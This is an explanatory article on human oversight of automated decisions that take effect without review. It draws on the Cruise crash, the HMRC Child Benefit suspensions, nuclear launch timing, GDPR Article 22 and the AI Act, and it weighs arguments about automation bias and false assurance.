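# Human oversight of automated decisions that take effect without review

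## What it means for an output to take effect without review

Human oversight of automated decisions means having people watch an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. Welfare agencies, hospitals, carmakers and armed forces all rely on it in some form. In the simplest arrangement, the system produces a score or a recommendation, a person reads it, and nothing happens until that person acts. In many systems, though, the output goes straight to an *effector*, which is whatever turns an output into a change in the world, such as brakes, a payment system, a debt notice or a launch order. *Review* happens when a person examines a particular output and can stop or change it. An output takes effect without review when it reaches the effector before anyone has reviewed it.

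### Three wrong outputs

On the night of 3 June 2022, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, began a left turn across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane for buses and right turns only. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The other driver went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right side. *Cruise Updates Software in 80 Robotaxis After Crash* (Hope, 2022) reports that the crash injured two people. The prediction was wrong, and the car braked without a person reviewing it first. Cruise points out that the police put most of the blame on the other driver, and that this was the only such event in more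 than 123,560 driverless turns of the same kind. Both points are fair, but they concern how good the software was and leave open whether anyone could have overruled it.

The benefit case is slower and much larger. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to parents who live in the UK. In 2024 it began checking residence against the Home Office's air travel records, first in a pilot and then, from August 2025, on a much larger scale. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes the process. Analysts matched claimants to flight data, and a match suggested that someone had left the country and stayed away. HMRC staff then opened an enquiry, suspended the payment at once and wrote to the claimant asking for proof of residence. A parent in Belfast might fly abroad from Northern Ireland, return through Dublin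 and drive home across the land border. The flight data would show a departure but no return, so the output would wrongly be "possibly non-resident" and the payment would stop. HMRC suspended 23,794 claims between August and October 2025 and later confirmed 59% of them, roughly 14,000, as eligible. The true share may be somewhat lower, because HMRC began accepting confirmation by telephone, without documents, after the problem became public.

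In the missile warning case, suppose a satellite falsely reports the hot plume of a Russian missile. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the American procedure minute by minute. The satellite data reach the early-warning teams about one minute after a launch, and by minute four the teams must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat. If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the President and call whichever advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the President at about minute nine. Ground radars should pick up real missiles between minutes ten and fifteen, and the President has until about minute seventeen to decide. The launch order goes out by minute twenty, and land-based missiles start to leave their silos at minute twenty-two.

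Here the effector is the launch order. People are involved at every step, but only one of them can decide. The Congressional Research Service (2024) cites General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, who described his job as giving advice, while the authority to order a launch lies with the President.

### In the loop, on the loop, and nobody there

The usual terms describe where people stand relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a *human in the loop*, nothing happens until a person approves the output, as with the launch order. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, like a test driver with hands near the wheel. The Cruise car made its turn with no person in either position. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, records much the same usage in American defence circles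 and sees the appeal of such simple terms for the relation between people and automation.

These terms can still mislead. The guide *Human Agency and Oversight*, which restates definitions from an EU expert group, calls intervention in every decision cycle "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases, even though *in the loop* sounds like the ideal. Its definition of *on the loop* also includes intervention during the system's design, which is unrelated to stopping a particular output. In its early work on robotic weapons, Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited.

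One way to assess human oversight is to ask whether the person can alter the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treats the person as an "oracle", a term from the theory of computation for an outside source that a program consults. It calls a set-up "trivial monitoring" if the person can only halt the process. Its example is a route planner that offers a driver one route, to take or leave. A planner that offers several routes lets the driver choose between them at the end, and one that asks questions throughout lets the driver influence the whole computation. Trivial monitoring can still be important for safety, but how much it helps to stop a process depends on the situation that stopping leaves behind.

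It also matters which output the person examines. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers can lose income support for missing appointments and other obligations. An official decided whether a job seeker had a reasonable excuse, and if the official recorded that there was none, the computer cancelled the payment. In April 2022 Parliament made cancellation discretionary, which meant someone had to consider whether it was the right response to each person's failure, but nobody changed the software or the procedure. Officials continued to examine the excuse but not the decision to cancel. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the resulting cancellations, which affected 964 job seekers, were unlawful. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the responsible department, DEWR, now promises to consider each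 job seeker's circumstances before it reduces or cancels a payment.

### Timing, capacity and detection

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. To monitor, overseers must get the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and an action that will work in the circumstances. Much of this reduces to three conditions simple enough to write as formulas.

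Timing depends on the *time to harm*, the interval between the moment a system issues an output and the moment its harm becomes unavoidable. When the system does not wait for anyone, review can work only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm.

A car at 40 mph covers about 18 metres a second. If it is 50 metres away when the software makes its mistake, everything on the left-hand side, including any delay on a video link, must take less than three seconds in total.

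When the system does wait for review, the inequality matters less than what happens during the wait. The system needs a *safe waiting state*, a condition in which it can pause without causing harm. A car parked at the kerb is in a safe waiting state, but a car halfway through a left turn usually isn't. The Cruise vehicle was hit after it had stopped to let the danger pass.

HMRC's two rollouts since the pilot are easy to compare because both gave claimants a month to send in their evidence. In 2025 HMRC suspended payment during that month, but since March 2026 it has kept paying until the month is over. Only the later version is safe for an eligible family during the wait. However, at the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for a first child, four more weeks of payment to someone who has emigrated cost the state about £108.

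Nuclear warning is harder because there are two deadlines. If the warning is false, the harm becomes unavoidable when the missiles leave their silos. If it is true, waiting may mean losing those missiles on the ground, since on Blair's timeline the first incoming warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. Allowing for assessment and transmission, Blair estimates that the President has up to seven minutes to deliberate. NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear risk, estimates two to three minutes at best.

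In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) note that a president can always decline to fire and keep gathering information, and loses less by waiting if the country's forces can survive an attack. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start to launch at minute 35 or later, after the first warheads have landed. The tightest deadline therefore comes from the silos and from the risk of losing command of the other forces. A force that can survive an attack is the closest thing this setting has to a safe waiting state, although waiting could still mean being hit.

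Capacity is a matter of arithmetic:

outputs per hour × hours per review ≤ number of reviewers.

HMRC's 2024 pilot opened 3,656 enquiries in about ten months, fewer than a hundred a week. In the week of 20 October 2025, HMRC opened 5,240. If a proper check of one claimant's records takes fifteen minutes (an assumed figure) and staff work 35 hours a week, they would have to check about 150 outputs an hour, which would occupy 38 people full time. In practice it would take more, because outputs arrive in bunches and people take breaks. If a queue forms, the wait also uses up some of the time available before harm occurs.

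No employee is a reviewer in the sense that the formula requires, either. In the pilot, experienced staff checked the payroll tax records for signs that each claimant was still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before any payments stopped. Experienced staff were not available in time for the 2025 rollout, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. The National Audit Office reports that staff made this decision at a working level, in a workshop, with no formal assessment of the risk. When enquiries resumed in March 2026, HMRC restored the check and capped new cases at 50 a week, rising to 100 in the second half of April. Assuming fifteen minutes per case, as before, one person could handle either number.

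Detection is what remains when there is time enough and there are people enough. Let *N* be the number of outputs, *e* the share that are wrong, and *c* the *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops. Then

wrong outputs released = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

If a system makes 100,000 decisions and 2% are wrong, it makes 2,000 errors. Reviewers who catch 70% of these stop 1,400 and leave 600 wrong decisions in force. Either halving the error rate to 1% or raising the catch rate to 85% would reduce that to 300. Which is cheaper will differ from system to system, but an agency that has never measured its reviewers' catch rate cannot know.

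The formula holds only if the reviewer sees every output. If staff review only half of them, the effective catch rate falls from 70% to 35%, and 1,300 errors get through instead of 600. The formula also omits *false alarms*, which are correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly stops. If a reviewer stops 1% of the 98,000 correct decisions, that creates 980 false alarms, more than the 600 errors that get through under full review.

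HMRC's figures allow a rough version of the same calculation. By mid-November 2025, HMRC had reinstated 5,327 payments after a simplified payroll check. Running that check before suspending anyone would have spared about 5,300 of the roughly 14,000 eligible claimants, which would have been worthwhile, but it would have missed the other 8,700 or so, who made up most of the errors. The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of over 8,000 genuine claimants who lost payments without warning, probably because it counts only this remaining group.

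In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for EU institutions' use of personal data, asks organisations to confirm that they measure operators' average reaction time, set a maximum workload for each shift and track an error detection rate. These checks correspond closely to timing, capacity and detection.

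### The reviewer in name only

An organisation may appoint a reviewer who cannot meet one of these conditions. If harm occurs before the reviewer can react, the reviewer can only watch the error happen. If outputs arrive faster than anyone can read them and the system does not hold them back, most go through unread. If the reviewer reads every output but has no way to tell which ones are wrong, approval adds little more than a signature. In all of these cases the catch rate is at or near zero, so the formula gives about 2,000 wrong decisions out of 100,000, the same as with no reviewer.

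So the job title of the person acting on an output is weak evidence that anyone reviewed it. HMRC told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making, since staff made each suspension by hand. Staff did make the suspensions, but they were acting on a travel match with known gaps, and the main check that could have exposed a bad match now came after the money had stopped. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concludes more generally that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes in effect equivalent to an automated one. European data protection law has a related concept, the *solely automated decision*, which is a decision with no meaningful human involvement.

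### Filters, and four views of the problem

An organisation can also use an automatic check, called an *output filter*, to pass, block or change an output before it reaches an effector. A benefits agency could, for instance, block any suspension for non-residence where the child was born after the supposed departure, which is one of the anomalies found in HMRC's data. A filter takes a fraction of a second and is not affected by fatigue, so timing and capacity are seldom a problem. The formula applies to a filter as it does to a person, but a filter can detect only the kinds of error that its designers anticipated and that its inputs reveal, whereas a person can telephone the claimant or notice something that no one thought to write a rule about.

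The San Francisco crash is a caution here, because the safety feature that made the car brake relied on a mistaken prediction about where the other car was going. The feature, called the "reflexive planner", was designed to interrupt a manoeuvre when a severe frontal collision seemed imminent. It worked much as an output filter does, replacing "continue the turn" with "stop", and it acted faster than any person could have.

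There are roughly four views on how to control such systems. Some people would require a person to approve any output with serious consequences before it takes effect. Others distrust that approval, because hurried or deferential reviewers let errors through while everyone else assumes that somebody has checked. A third group would rather build automatic limits between output and action, to block the worst outputs whether or not anyone is watching. A fourth would let the system act first and correct its errors afterwards, much as HMRC did in 2025 when it suspended payments, asked for evidence and then paid the arrears to those who turned out to be eligible.

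## The case for requiring a person's approval before action

One argument for having a person approve serious outputs before they take effect is that a system's data is limited. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives everyday examples. An algorithm may flag an unusually large sum as a sign of fraud when somebody has only misplaced a comma. It may draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address. A warehouse employee who clocked in late can look like an underperformer until a manager notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment.

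A current language model would probably catch the comma too, so this argument is weaker than it was against simple scoring rules. It remains as strong where no record contains the deciding fact and someone has to ask for it. The Dutch authority accepts that people have biases of their own and may struggle to consider many factors at once.

The argument from responsibility would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. Chiodo and colleagues trace the idea of "meaningful human control" to a worry about responsibility gaps, where a system does harm and nobody can fairly answer for it. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, summarises an influential version of the idea by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. On their account, a system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear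 responsibility for the consequences.

An organisation can usually be held legally liable for a decision whether or not anyone approved it. Requiring approval adds a particular official who had the case in front of her and could have stopped the action. If she knows she will have to answer for the result, she has a reason to examine the case.

The last argument for requiring a person's approval is that an authority owes reasons to anyone it refuses. An applicant who is told that her March payslip is missing can send it, whereas one who is given only a score has nothing to dispute. Software can also give specific reasons, and may do so reliably when the rules are simple. But requiring an official to write and defend the reasons is still useful, because the official must then have some before refusing.

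### Article 22 of the GDPR

The main European rule is Article 22 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Its preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

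In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) held that Article 22 of the GDPR applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court also held that the article, though worded as a right, is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, concludes from this that a person should review the case before the final decision.

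The prohibition on decisions made by machine alone does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This matters for disability benefits, where the whole claim may depend on medical evidence.

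Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not list those rights for decisions that a statute authorises, which is the exception a benefits agency would most likely use. The CJEU relied on the preamble to hold that the authorising law must provide them too.

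Under the GDPR, Article 22 does not apply if a reviewer examines the case before the decision is made. Where one of the article's exceptions applies, a reviewer may become involved only afterwards, when the affected person asks. This later review is not approval before action, and it may come too late for a claimant who needs this week's rent.

### When a score is already the decision

An organisation might try to satisfy Article 22 by having a machine produce a score and somebody else act on it. This was roughly SCHUFA's position. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, named in the case only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that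 its customers made the actual decisions.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. If SCHUFA were treated as having decided nothing, it would not have owed OQ this information. The lender might have owed it to her but would not have had it.

The CJEU held that a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it. This was the point in doubt; as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 covers refusals of credit. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. They reasoned that treating such a score as mere preparation for a decision would make Article 22 easy to circumvent.

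The judges looked at what usually happened after a low score, and they did not consider a bank employee at the end of the process a sufficient safeguard. HMRC's travel matches, which led straight to suspension in 2025, would look rather similar under this approach, although the judgment does not bind British authorities.

The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. It clearly covers a bank that refuses nearly every applicant with a low score, but it is less clear whether it covers one that refuses 60% of them. A high rate of agreement with the scores also does not prove strong reliance, because someone who reviewed accurate scores carefully would agree with most of them.

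### What makes involvement meaningful

European data protection authorities warn in joint guidelines, quoted by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". According to Levitina, the guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider sources of information besides the system's output.

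The Dutch paper lists questions for the people who design the process. Can assessors see more than the algorithm saw? Can they correct its data, or contact the person affected when a field looks odd? The authority warns that if assessors have no room to judge whether other facts are relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated.

Formal power is not enough if the job discourages its use. In one of the paper's examples, an intermediary handling insurance claims tells both the algorithm's designers and the human assessors not to favour policyholders too often. In another, an assessor interviews a job applicant and decides she lacks leadership qualities, then begins to doubt this because an algorithm gave her cover letter a 9. The assessor's impression may be better evidence than the score, but it is harder to defend.

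Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *Meaningful human involvement* that human involvement in recruitment must extend to every candidate, including those with low scores. If an employer reads only the fifty best-scoring applications, the machine alone has rejected everyone else. Having managers and psychologists help design the scoring model is not enough, because none of them considered the particular applicant.

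The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes the report's conclusion that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

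Independence is probably the hardest of these to arrange, because a reviewer who has read the recommendation can no longer judge the case without it in mind. One of the Dutch examples suggests a way around this. A delivery company gives each customer complaint to both an algorithm and an employee. The algorithm looks at the customer's rating, the employee judges whether the complaint is specific and serious, and the company decides only after both have finished. This takes more work than asking someone to confirm a result, since the employee has to assess every complaint.

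Most of these tests concern what the reviewer can see, what she may change, and how free she is to disagree. The EDPS goes further and defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. An agency could give its staff every power on the Dutch list and still fail the EDPS's test if their interventions did not improve the decisions.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

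Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include those used to assess eligibility for essential public benefits, to be designed so that people can oversee them. In the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. They must be free to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not to use the system at all.

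The list, which activeMind.legal also reproduces, ends with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". This is similar to a safe waiting state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human confirmation before action for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The power to reverse an output or stop a system does not amount to a general duty to approve outputs in advance. A person may reverse an output only after it has taken effect, and a person with a stop button may be monitoring the system without approving each output.

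*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of the responsibility for automation bias on the companies that provide the systems and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes. A provider that puts a warning on the screen still can't reduce the caseload of the office that buys the software.

Article 14 also does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, was published on 24 July, nine days before most of the Act was due to apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that it postpones all the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, including those for benefits,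 and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. They were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards. Until the requirements apply, a refused claimant in the EU can rely on Article 22 but not on Article 14.

### The duty to find out

English public law applies to officials who make a decision themselves but rely on a machine's advice. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Britain's statutory safeguards for solely automated decisions do not cover these officials, and turns instead to *Tameside*, a House of Lords case reported in 1977.

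A newly elected council decided to keep its selective grammar schools and drop its predecessor's plan for comprehensive ones. It had little time to select the pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State judged the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had considered the right question, which was whether these difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. He also asked whether the minister had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. Lord Diplock thought the minister had not, because he never established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

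Lord Diplock's first question, whether the decision-maker asked the right question, fits automated advice well. If the statute requires an official to decide whether the claimant is entitled, she asks the wrong question when she asks, "is there any reason to disagree with this recommendation?" On the second, whether she made reasonable inquiries, Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, the official should examine the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far she should inquire would depend on the statute and on how heavily she relies on the output.

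A claimant would still struggle to win on this ground. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that how much to inquire is mainly the authority's decision. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability may become central to a rational decision. If Huq is right, an agency that has never measured its software's error rate could be acting unlawfully even if a conscientious official signed every letter.

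### A refused benefit

Suppose Lena, who lives in an EU country, applies for a housing benefit open to people with savings below €10,000. She has €4,150.00. The software misses the decimal point when it reads her bank statement and records €415,000. It recommends refusal, and an official signs the refusal.

In one version of the office, the official must get through 300 recommended refusals in a seven-hour day, which gives her 84 seconds for each. Her screen shows Lena's name, the recommendation and a button marked "confirm". The bank statement is in another system she can't open. To disagree, she needs her team leader's permission, and disagreements count against the team's targets. The office writes to Lena that she does not meet the financial conditions. The official's approval is a formality by any of the tests above.

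In another version, the official opens the statement before she sees the recommendation. She notices that Lena is two months behind on her rent despite supposedly having €415,000, finds the decimal point error, and awards the benefit on her own authority. If she had found that Lena really was over the limit, she would have refused, citing the figure and the date of the statement, and the refusal would still have been her own decision even though it agreed with the software.

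Most real offices fall somewhere between these. If the official has full access and authority but still only 84 seconds, she has little chance to use either. If she checks the savings figure carefully but never considers a hardship rule that would let her pay Lena anyway, she has decided whether the figure is right but left the question of hardship to the software. Australian officials did much the same when they examined job seekers' excuses but not the cancellation of their payments.

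Suppose instead that she agrees with the software in 98% of cases. This proves little if the software is right about 98% of the time, but the agency would do well to keep evidence that she reached her own conclusions, such as notes on the file or a record of the cases in which she disagreed. Lena turning out to have €415,000 wouldn't help the first office either, because the official would have signed the same letter if the figure had been wrong.

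Lena's rights depend on whether the signature was a real decision. If it was a formality, Article 22 applies and the refusal is unlawful unless an exception covers it. If one does, she can demand human intervention and an explanation of the logic. If the signature was a real decision, she loses those rights, even if the software greatly influenced the result. As Levitina observes, this gives organisations a motive to claim human involvement, and someone who never learns that a machine took part can hardly challenge that claim. Levitina proposes that organisations disclose the automated part in every case and explain how much the person contributed.

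### Which outputs need approval

None of these laws requires approval for every output. Article 22 covers decisions according to their effect on a person, and the AI Act covers systems according to their use. American state laws vary in the same way. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, Just Tech's survey of legislation, contrasts two laws from 2025. Virginia's requires "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions, while Kentucky's makes human review of public-sector algorithms depend on the risk or the use.

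Within a category that does need approval, though, reviewing a sample is not enough. This follows from the ICO's point about low-scoring candidates, because each applicant is entitled to consideration, and carefully reviewing someone else's file does not provide it. The choice of category therefore determines how much time review takes. If an agency handles 100,000 claims a year and a proper review takes fifteen minutes, reviewing all of them takes 25,000 hours. If a fifth of the claims are recommended refusals, reviewing only those takes 5,000 hours.

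Read literally, Article 22 covers awards as well as refusals, since both have legal effects. The reasons for requiring approval are much weaker for awards. Few people want an explanation when they are granted a benefit, and a wrong award costs the state money that it can sometimes recover. A legislature could sensibly use the statutory exception to let software grant benefits while leaving refusals to officials. This would lead to some overpayment, and fraudsters would learn what the software accepts.

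Approval also protects some claimants better than others. An agency that proposes to stop a benefit can keep paying it during the review, as HMRC now does, but a new applicant like Lena waits without the money. Requiring an official to approve the refusal helps her most if the official decides quickly or the agency makes a provisional payment in the meantime.

A nuclear launch order is the extreme case, and several nuclear powers have pledged to keep a person in that decision. A car's automatic brakes are different because there is no time to ask anyone, and nobody needs to weigh a passenger's personal circumstances before the car brakes. The reasons for wanting someone answerable apply instead to the earlier decision to allow the car on the road. Crick reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommends a similar step for high-risk AI in general, which would need approval before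 anyone could use it. This is *institutional oversight*, scrutiny of whether and how a body may use a system at all, and it can take months without delaying any of the system's outputs.

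## The case that human approval gives false assurance

People who distrust an automated system may drop their objection once they learn that an official approves every decision. If the official rarely catches errors, requiring approval makes matters worse, because the errors continue with less pressure to fix or abandon the system. This is the main worry of critics of human approval, most of whom do not want software to decide alone but want evidence that review works before anyone relies on it.

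### The work that automation leaves to people

The argument predates modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considered industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator took over when something went wrong. Designers tended to see the operator as unreliable, so they automated whatever they could. This left the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and with less practice at them.

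A skilled operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argues that a skilled operator who has spent years watching a computer do the job may have become a novice again. Yet the operator has to take over when something is wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. The operator also has no time to get a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to do this.

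Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later operators would not have those skills. Something similar could happen in a benefits office. An official who assessed housing claims for ten years before the software arrived can recognise an odd bank statement, but someone hired afterwards to confirm its recommendations may never learn to.

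Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. More fundamentally, if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, even an alert operator has what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task" in judging which of its decisions are wrong.

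That is too strong as a general claim. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it, and a reviewer may have information that the computer lacks. Where neither is true, the argument is hard to escape, and it becomes stronger as the software improves. Let *f* be the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly stop, with *e* the error rate and *c* the catch rate as before. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

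*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The left side is the share of outputs that reviewers correct, and the right side is the share they make wrong. If the software is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, *f* must stay below about 1.4%. If the software's error rate falls to 0.5% and reviewers still catch 70% of its errors, *f* must stay below about 0.35%. This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often are not. Wrongly refusing someone housing benefit usually does more harm than wrongly paying it.

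Bainbridge still wanted people in the control room. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Since a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, the training would have to cover general strategies. The plants that needed intervention least often might therefore have to spend the most on training. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

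Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that the usual remedies of training, procedures and design can also worsen the problems engineers use them to solve.

### Twelve doubtful assumptions

The EDPS's 2025 paper on oversight, which draws on Bainbridge, rejects twelve common assumptions. The two about the technology are that a system will encounter only the conditions its designers expected and that it will refer unusual cases to a person. Software can't refer a case it doesn't recognise as unusual. If a claimant's payslips contradict her declared income, for example, the software may refuse her claim unless someone has written a rule to refer such conflicts to an official.

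The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) denies that automation leaves people's judgement unaffected, that a decision stops being automated because someone supervises it, and that combining a person with a machine necessarily gives better results. It also doubts that reviewers have real authority to disagree, or workable means of doing so. Both were lacking in Poland's job centres, where from 2014 to 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to change someone's group, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do it. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

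False assurance can also come from assuming that explanations improve oversight or that oversight can make up for a poor system. An explanation may make reviewers more trusting by showing how the software handles ordinary cases without revealing that the case under review is beyond it. An organisation that expects reviewers to catch the errors has less reason to test its software properly.

The last three assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions. In the Basque Country, judges received scores from a tool that predicts severe violence by a partner, but reportedly often lacked the training to interpret them. Intentions matter because reviewers may share their employer's interest in a wrong result. For example, someone who reviews premiums for an insurer may be content with one that is too high.

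The EDPS chose these cases because oversight had failed in them, so they show that each assumption can be false, but not how often it is false.

### How a requirement can protect a bad system

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and the remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green found no policy that required an agency to test beforehand how well its staff and the algorithm worked together.

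Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies ask, since most of the research finds that they follow bad advice and overrule good advice. Green's survey predates the current generation of AI, and many of the studies it draws on concern risk scores and forecasts.

The second objection is that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court knew of doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness. It required a list of these concerns to accompany the scores and otherwise relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

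Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that must not change any. The court could reasonably answer that a score may inform a judge without determining the sentence, much as a probation officer's report does. But that leaves open whether judges can tell when a score is wrong. Green argues that if officials must often overrule an algorithm because it is inaccurate, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

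Human review can also exempt a system from stricter rules, as a current dispute in the United States shows. An April 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the President's executive office, requires federal agencies to have safeguards for "high-impact" AI systems, including an impact assessment, staff training and an opportunity for people to appeal. Agencies can waive these safeguards. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety.

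*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied this test. DHS listed several tools that the memo presumes to be high-impact but decided they were not, because it did not fully rely on their outputs when making decisions. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward writing in a personal capacity, calls this a loophole.

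One system that DHS does not class as high-impact is a surveillance tower at the border. The tower's software detects objects in camera images, assesses whether each is likely to be a person and alerts agents. DHS justifies the classification by saying that the AI merely reports the presence of something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't scan the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

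Froude also argues that nobody can judge independently after seeing an AI's output. Taken literally, this would make almost every tool high-impact and defeat the purpose of the category. The argument about the tower is better. An agent who responds to an alert can check whether someone is there, but armed officers have already gone to that person because of the alert. DHS could say that any arrest depends on what the agent then finds. Both points may be true, since under the memo the output need only be "a" principal basis, not the only one.

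Whoever is right about the tower, an agency can claim that people review its outputs and so avoid the assessment and training that might show whether they do it well.

### Who gets the blame

When review fails, people tend to ask why the reviewer did not stop the error. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares a reviewer in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The reviewer takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

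In 1979 a clogged pipe set off an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The pipe had caused trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the cooling water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off backup pumps that had started automatically. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", though it also described systemic problems. Newspaper headlines blamed human error.

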